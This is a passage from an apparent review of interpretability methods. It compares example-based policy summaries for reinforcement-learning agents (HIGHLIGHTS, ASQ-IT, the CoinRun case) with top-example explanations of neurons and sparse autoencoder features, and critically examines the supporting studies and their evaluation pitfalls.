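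Frost and colleagues tested this in a grid of four connected rooms. Participants watched ten clips of an agent, then answered questions about what it would do from other starting positions. In one task, they picked the agent's real behavior from three videos. The agent usually succeeded when it started in the room where it had trained and usually failed when it started in the test room. In the other, participants predicted whether an agent would reach its goal.

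| Clips shown | Picking the real behavior | Predicting success or failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 4% | 63% |
| Critical states | 15% | 64% |
| Counterfactual | 36% | 69% |
| Guessing | 33% | 50% |

People who saw random clips or critical states did far worse than chance at the first task. None of their clips showed the agent in the test room, and one of the wrong videos showed a policy that always succeeded, so they probably expected the success they had seen to continue. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere.

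Counterfactual clips corrected this mistake but raised accuracy only slightly above guessing, and each group in this task had ten people. The differences in the second task were not statistically significant. Each agent in that task could succeed from only one of the four rooms, so if the questions covered the rooms equally, always predicting failure would have been right 75% of the time, more often than any group was.

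The method is best at exposing failures that affect a whole region, such as a room. If only 1% of reachable states lead to failure, ten clips from random states have less than a 10% chance of showing a failure. The second policy also has to be good at exploring. Frost and colleagues programmed theirs by hand to reach every part of a small grid, which would be much harder in a large environment.

Counterfactual trajectories would not have exposed the CoinRun agent either, because they move the agent but not the coin. Wherever the second policy took the agent in a training level, the coin would still be at the end.

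### Importance depends on the agent's own estimates

HIGHLIGHTS can miss dangers that the agent has not learned about, because it relies on the agent's own Q-values. Suppose an agent driving on an icy bridge can brake, change lanes or keep going, and gives all three actions a Q-value of 5. Like Pac-Man's junction C, this state has an importance of 0. But if braking would send the car off the bridge, braking's true value might be −100, and the state's importance should be 105.

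The CoinRun agent had a similar blind spot. Langosco and colleagues examined its estimates of future reward for 950 images from different parts of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference. The agent estimated the value of states, not individual actions, so HIGHLIGHTS would need some adaptation to score its play. But a score based on these estimates would give little weight to the moment a viewer most needs to see, when the agent passes a coin.

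The estimates did not even reliably predict the agent's behavior. They were highest when the agent was touching the end wall, but it ran straight through the wall when it could.

When a simulator has a correct scoring rule, researchers can measure importance by replaying the game with different actions, as Grushin and colleagues did. Another remedy is to let viewers decide what to look at. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) describes a system that searches a library of recorded play for clips that match a viewer's query. With a driving agent, a viewer can use menus to ask for clips in which the car starts behind another car in the top lane and ends in the bottom lane. The system translates the query into a logical formula and shows up to four matching clips, chosen at random, with an option to load more. It does not use the agent's Q-values to choose them.

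The researchers first checked whether people without training in logic could use the system. Forty people matched queries to videos or written descriptions, choosing from four answers each time. On four of the six questions, about 90% were right. Most errors came from confusing positions, such as "behind" and "in front of," or from misunderstanding conditions that applied to the middle of a clip.

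A second study tested whether queries help people find a fault. The researchers built a car that drove normally until it was in the second lane with another car below it on the screen, at which point it tried to cause a collision. Thirteen graduate students saw two videos of the fault and suggested what triggered it. Eight then used ASQ-IT to investigate, while five watched clips of 40 varied, important moments picked by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV.

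The ASQ-IT group improved its average score from 1.0 to 1.88 out of 3, while the HIGHLIGHTS group fell from 2.0 to 1.4. Four of the eight ASQ-IT users gave the exact trigger as their final answer, compared with one of the five HIGHLIGHTS users. The groups are too small to establish which system is better, and the HIGHLIGHTS group had less room to improve. The scoring also changed. At first, people could earn 2 points for including the right trigger among several guesses, but at the end they had to give a single answer.

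ASQ-IT users could look for evidence against their ideas. One user suspected that being above another car was the trigger in any lane, so they searched for cases outside the second lane. A HIGHLIGHTS user could not do this and complained that even 100 videos would not help "because I need to refute."

Queries are also limited to the facts about a state that an expert chose in advance to include in the menus. Many participants in the first study wanted to see how the car would react to obstacles or emergency vehicles, which were difficult or impossible to request. ASQ-IT also retrieves only recorded behavior. If a search for the car merging in front of a truck finds nothing, the agent may avoid doing so, or there may have been no trucks in the recordings. Someone who suspected the CoinRun agent and searched its training levels for clips of it running past a coin would find none.

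### Selected clips hide how often things happen

Choosing clips by importance removes information about how often each behavior occurs. The CoinRun network that fails one level in 200 would fail about 50 times in 10,000 levels. Those failures alone could fill ten five-clip summaries, and the successes alone could fill nearly 2,000. A viewer shown any one of these summaries could not tell whether the behavior in it was typical or exceptional, as with the clip that made the expert Frogger player look indecisive.

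Viewers may try to estimate the missing frequencies by counting clips. In the ASQ-IT study, HIGHLIGHTS users had to pick the trigger for another fault from a list, and they relied mainly on which option appeared most often. One said the "decision was based on what I saw most." But how often something appears in a selected set depends on the selection rule as well as the agent.

Captions that state how often each event occurred would be more reliable. ASQ-IT could supply the numbers, since it already searches its library for matching clips.

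Each number still needs a clear definition, because two correct figures for the same behavior can give very different impressions. Suppose a car has one close call in each of three games out of 50. If each game lasts 1,000 steps and each close call lasts ten, close calls occur in 6% of games but only 0.06% of steps.

A frequency also describes only the conditions in which someone recorded the agent. The caption "collected the coin in 199 of 200 levels" could be accurate for training levels, yet it would make viewers even more confident that the CoinRun agent seeks the coin.

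### What examining the network can add

Researchers can also look inside the network for signs of what the agent responds to. *Understanding RL Vision* does this with attribution, which estimates how much different parts of a network's activity contribute to its output. In one layer, the researchers found features that responded to coins, enemies, spinning saws and other objects. They could see which objects raised or lowered the network's estimate of the agent's chance of success.

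The researchers tested their interpretation by changing the network's weights to make it blind to saws. Over 10,000 levels, failures caused by saws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while failures caused by enemies hardly changed. Clips could have shown that the agent avoided saws, but not which part of the network it used to detect them. When the researchers instead made the saws invisible, the original network hit a saw in 32.20% of levels. This is well above 12.76%, so the edited network must still have had another way to detect saws, which they had not found.

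Attribution on training levels can support the same wrong conclusion as clips from those levels, so the features it identifies are not enough on their own. The CoinRun network had a feature that detected coins and could raise its estimate of success, which might suggest that it had learned to seek the coin. But the same network also ran past coins when they had been moved, although this was tested in a slightly different version of the game.

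Examining a network is more useful when researchers also alter the environment. Langosco and colleagues' attribution maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, which suggested that the wall might matter. The team got clearer evidence by varying the coin and the agent's position separately and checking how the network's estimates changed.

How well these methods work also depends on the agent's training. In the paper that reported the saw experiment, the features of a network trained on only 100 levels were much harder to interpret.

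A policy that people can read directly avoids some of these difficulties. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) includes a case study of a decision tree policy trained in a grid where the goal was always in the top right corner. A reader can check whether any rule in such a tree refers to the goal's position, even if the goal never moved during training. This works because the tree itself determines the agent's actions. Milani and colleagues point out that a readable model that only imitates another policy learns from the states in its example runs, so it may not be reliable in new states.

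## Examples used to explain neurons and datasets

To decide whether part of a network detects coins, researchers usually look at the inputs that make it respond most strongly. Like someone watching highlights of an agent's behavior, they must then judge how the part behaves in general from a few extreme cases.

A neuron is a unit in a neural network that combines the numbers it receives into one number, called its activation, and passes it on. A neuron in an image model might have an activation of 8 for a photo of a dog and 0.1 for a photo of a bridge. To explain the neuron, researchers run the model on a large collection of inputs, rank them by activation and look at the top ten or so. Examples shown for this purpose are called exemplars. If all ten show dogs, the neuron looks like a dog detector, but it may also respond less strongly to cats.

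Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of a few patterns from a long learned list. They call each pattern a feature. These features are inside the network, unlike the features of a state in earlier sections, such as a car's speed. Each network feature has its own activation, which is zero for most inputs.

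### The BERT illusion

BERT is a language model Google released in 2018. Its final layer represents a sentence as a list of numbers, one for each neuron. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues gave the model sentences from Wikipedia, books, questions on the website Quora, and a question-answering dataset. For each of these four collections, annotators looked for patterns in the sentences that most activated a neuron.

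Suppose the Wikipedia sentences that activate a neuron most all describe battles, while the sentences from novels that activate it most all describe someone leaving a room. A researcher who had only the Wikipedia sentences would call it a military history neuron, but that label wouldn't fit the sentences from novels. The study found a real neuron for which three of the four collections each suggested a description that seemed convincing but was incompatible with the other two. On average, annotators found 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections.

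The researchers also tested random directions, which are mixtures of all the neurons in random proportions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, gives the results:

| Sentences shown to annotators | Sets with a pattern |
| --- | --- |
| Top examples for 25 neurons | 80% |
| Top examples for 33 random directions | 82% |
| 29 sets of random sentences | 14% |

A pattern in a neuron's top examples is therefore very weak evidence that the neuron has a special role, since a random mixture of neurons produces a pattern just as often. Bolukbasi and colleagues gave three reasons for these misleading patterns. First, BERT places sentences from different collections in different regions of its activation space, so the top examples for a given direction differ between collections. Second, sentences close together in that space tend to be alike, so the top examples in any direction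 usually have something in common. Third, people are inclined to see patterns, as they did in 14% of the random sets of sentences.

Later work has confirmed the warning and tried to address it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites the study as evidence that researchers cannot rely on top examples alone. *NeuronScope* (2026) combines text from chats and web pages and looks for several concepts per neuron. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) repeatedly resamples the data to see whether an explanation changes, then gives each neuron a set of possible concepts instead of one. Testing a description on a new collection can show that it was true only of the old one. But passing this test doesn't show that the model uses that neuron or direction for anything, as the 2026 review notes.

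### Typical examples and criticisms

A few typical examples can also make a dataset seem more uniform than it is. *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) introduced MMD-critic, a program that picks both prototypes, which are typical of the data, and criticisms, which are examples that the prototypes represent badly.

The program measures how well the prototypes match the data with the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions. For n items x and m prototypes z,

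MMD² = (1/n²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/nm) Σ k(xᵢ, zⱼ) + (1/m²) Σ k(zᵢ, zⱼ),

where each sum covers all pairs and k is a similarity score, such as one that is 1 for identical items and close to 0 for very different ones. The three parts are the average similarity within the data, twice the average similarity between the data and the prototypes, and the average similarity among the prototypes. The distance is small when the prototypes resemble much of the data but not each other.

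Suppose a dataset has ten photos of dogs: four standing, four lying down and two in costume. Let the similarity be 1 for two photos of the same kind (or a photo and itself) and 0 otherwise. The first part of the formula is then (16 + 16 + 4)/100 = 0.36.

| Prototypes | MMD² |
| --- | --- |
| Standing | 0.36 − 0.80 + 1.00 = 0.56 |
| Costume | 0.36 − 0.40 + 1.00 = 0.96 |
| Standing and standing | 0.36 − 0.80 + 1.00 = 0.56 |
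| Standing and costume | 0.36 − 0.60 + 0.50 = 0.26 |
| Standing and lying down | 0.36 − 0.80 + 0.50 = 0.06 |

The program adds one prototype at a time, choosing the one that reduces the distance most. Here a standing dog and one lying down would reduce it equally, so the program could start with either and would then add the other.

To find criticisms, it calculates for each photo

f(x) = average similarity to the data − average similarity to the prototypes.

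The value of f is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 for a dog that is standing or lying down, and 0.2 − 0 = 0.2 for a dog in costume. The program picks the photos where f is furthest from zero, so it shows a dog in costume. It also favors criticisms that differ from one another. When Kim and colleagues ran it on real photos of two dog breeds, the criticisms included a black-and-white picture, dogs in motion and dogs in costumes.

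They then tested the examples on people. Each question showed examples of six groups of animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and asked which group a new photo belonged to. Guessing would have been right 17% of the time.

| Examples shown | Correct | Minutes per question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| Random sample | 55% | 1.31 |
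| Large set of unselected photos | 56% | 1.86 |

This was a pilot study with four participants, so the gain from criticisms could easily be due to chance. Jitkrittum (2017), who presented the paper to a reading group, was also concerned about the small number of participants. *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) later found no benefit from the criticisms. MMD-critic's examples scored an average of 50.6% with criticisms and 53.2% without them, with standard deviations of about 3.2 points. Showing what typical examples leave out is a sensible idea, but these results do not establish that it helps people.

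### Why strong activations are not enough

Explanations of neurons often pass a test that is too easy, in which researchers show people the inputs that activate a neuron most and ask whether the description fits them. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates the flaw with a neuron that responds to pets. In a dataset of six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo), the neuron is active for the dogs and the cat.

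| Description | Active pictures that fit it | Fitting pictures that are active | Overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| Cat | 33% | 100% | 33% |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Animal | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The usual test measures only the first column, where the broader description "animal" scores as well as "pet." The second column has the opposite weakness, since the narrower "dog" scores as well as "pet." The overlap is the number of pictures that both fit the description and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either, and only "pet" gets a perfect score on it. Oikarinen and colleagues examined 18 measures, and five passed their two basic checks for descriptions that are too narrow or too broad.

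Testing an explanation against all the data is expensive if people have to label every input. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues estimated that this would cost about $600 for one description of one neuron. They needed about 30 times fewer labels when they chose mostly inputs that were likely to affect the result. They then weighted each input to correct for how often they selected such inputs, so the sample still represented the whole dataset.

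Weak activations also matter when writing an explanation. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) gave a language model 40 short passages that activated a feature and had it describe the feature. A second language model then used the description to predict where the feature would be active. The researchers scored the description on 100 passages that activated the feature and 100 that did not. The activating passages included ten from each tenth of the range from weak to strong activation.

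They used two main tests. In detection, the second model judges whether a passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, it judges whether the marked words in a passage are the ones that activate the feature. The table gives median scores for more than 500 features.

| Passages used to write the description | Detection | Fuzzing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strongest activations only | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Random activating passages | 0.74 | 0.76 |
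| Passages from across the range | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| None (random description) | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Sampling more widely improved scores by only two to four points. Descriptions based on the strongest activations made it easier to reject passages that did not activate the feature, but harder to recognize weak activations. Wider sampling sometimes produced descriptions that were too broad. A test that used only strong activations would not have shown the advantage of wider sampling.

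Newer studies commonly include both top examples and examples from across the activation range. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the range, and tested descriptions on different articles from those used to write them. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a second model had to predict from the description how strongly each document activated the feature, so a description that worked only for extreme cases would score badly.

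### Tests with new examples

A description of a feature can fit every example shown and still cover texts that the feature does not respond to. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write ten new texts resembling those that activated a feature, then checked whether the feature responded. Of 1,347 features that were easy to interpret by the usual test, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. Such a feature might respond to some harmful requests but not to others very similar to them.

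People judged 79% of the new texts that failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% for other real examples. But the researchers had excluded many features at the start, including those with too few activating texts, so the 82 features do not show how common the problem is overall.

Viewers can also work from examples without a written description. In Paulo and Belrose (2025), *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, the researchers themselves looked at four passages that activated a feature and one that did not, and had to find the odd one out. They were right 65% of the time overall and 78% with the strongest activations, compared with 20% for guessing. However, they had more experience than most viewers would.

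*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) tested explanations of image features by having GPT-5.6-Terra predict which of two images would have the higher activation. The model did better with top examples than with descriptions it had written from such examples. But examples could still leave a feature's meaning unclear. One feature seemed to respond to pale tail feathers, but its strongest and weakest examples also fitted explanations based on the tail's pose or whether the bird was flying. The paper therefore also showed reconstructions of the image after changing the feature. Adding these to the strong and weak examples improved accuracy in seven of eight settings. Like moving the coin in CoinRun, changing the feature creates a case that can distinguish between explanations when the original examples cannot.

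### When the test gives away the answer

Using new examples does not guarantee a fair test. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a website that catalogs features. Most passages that activated a feature had the strongest activation in the middle because the program had cut them that way. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle word was marked scored 0.979, while the language models that read the descriptions scored 0.838. Chen had to reconstruct the marks because the site had not stored them, but another rule that only counted the marks scored 0.969.

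The language models were not necessarily relying on the middle word, since they rarely followed it in the few cases where it pointed to the wrong answer. But a high score on such a test is weak evidence that the description is good. Chen then cut passages at random points and also paired features with the wrong descriptions. One scoring model's predictions correlated with the true activations at 0.331 when it had the right descriptions and 0.013 when it had the wrong ones. That difference shows that the descriptions themselves were useful.

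The choice of examples also adds noise to feature scores. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored features repeatedly with different random samples of text. For one small language model, the sample accounted for 59% of the variation in a common score, while the type of sparse autoencoder accounted for less than 7%. On three of the four scores they studied, the ten best features from one sample had no reliable overlap with the ten best from another.

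Changing the collection of text can have a similar effect without changing the average. Van der Ben and colleagues found that average scores could stay steady while the scores of individual features changed a great deal. Similar typical scores, such as the detection scores of 0.74 and 0.76 that Paulo and colleagues found with two different collections, therefore offer little reassurance to a researcher who wants to know what one particular feature does.

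### How the two problems correspond

The parts of a policy summary have close counterparts in the explanation of a neuron:

| Policy summary | Explanation of a neuron or feature |
| --- | --- |
| State | Input, such as a sentence or photo |
| The agent's action in that state | Activation for that input |
| State importance, used to rank states | Activation, used to rank inputs |
| Recorded games | Collection of text or images |
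| Unshown states | The rest of the data, and inputs outside it |

Activation appears twice in the table because researchers both want to explain it and use it to choose the examples. State importance is separate from the action the agent takes, so five important driving clips can show a car braking, accelerating and changing lanes. But a neuron's top examples all show very high activation, like a summary of a car's braking that includes only its five hardest stops.

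The more serious difference is that an agent's actions affect which states it encounters, whereas a neuron's response to one sentence in a fixed collection has no effect on the next sentence. A car that keeps its distance will rarely get into the situations that a tailgating car encounters every day, which is why the agents in DISAGREEMENTS swap roles. If an update makes the car tailgate, old recordings will no longer represent the states it encounters.

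Errors also build up. If a viewer predicts each of a car's actions correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, the chance of predicting 20 actions in a row is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. After one wrong prediction, the viewer may be imagining the car in the wrong lane. A score for separate states, like the scores for separate passages, can therefore overstate how well a viewer understands longer behavior.

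Consecutive states are often almost identical, so if the summary includes one moment of a drive and the test includes the next, a viewer can succeed by remembering the clip. To avoid this, a summary can be tested on separate games, just as a description can be tested on separate articles.

### What policy summaries could adopt

Designers could choose states from across the range of importance instead of only the most important ones. Sequeira and Gervasio's Frogger summaries used a similar mix, but mixing too many kinds of clip confused viewers. Grouping clips under labels such as "routine" and "critical" might prevent this confusion.

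A program could also add criticisms to a finished summary. For viewers who copy the agent, Lage and colleagues' program favors typical states, which are much like prototypes. A second step could add some of the states where the simulated viewer still predicts the agent's action wrongly, especially those where a mistake would have serious consequences. Their study did not include this step, and the evidence from MMD-critic is too weak to assume that it would help.

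Lage and colleagues and Frost and colleagues both used the established method of testing viewers on states they had not been shown. This method would also be useful for written summaries. Admoni and colleagues compared SySLLM's claims with those of experts, but they could also have given each summary to a second language model and had it predict the agent's actions in new games. The hardest questions would be about pairs of similar states in which the agent acts differently, such as a car at a crosswalk with a pedestrian on the left or on the right.

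Such tests need controls like Chen's. Some viewers could see a summary of the wrong agent, to check whether a summary of the right one improves their predictions. Researchers should also include people who see no summary, as McCalmon and colleagues did, and report how well a simple rule does, such as always predicting failure in Frost and colleagues' task.

Huber and colleagues tested several summaries of each agent only when the clips were chosen at random. Researchers could also do this for selected clips, by varying the recorded games or starting the selection from different games, which would show how much a result depends on the particular clips.

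Selecting examples hides how often each behavior occurs, but weights like those in the study of crowd-sourced labels could restore some of that information. If a program makes near-collisions 20 times as likely to appear in the summary as ordinary driving, each near-collision should count one-twentieth as much as each moment of ordinary driving when estimating how often the car has them. A program could calculate this estimate and put it in a caption.
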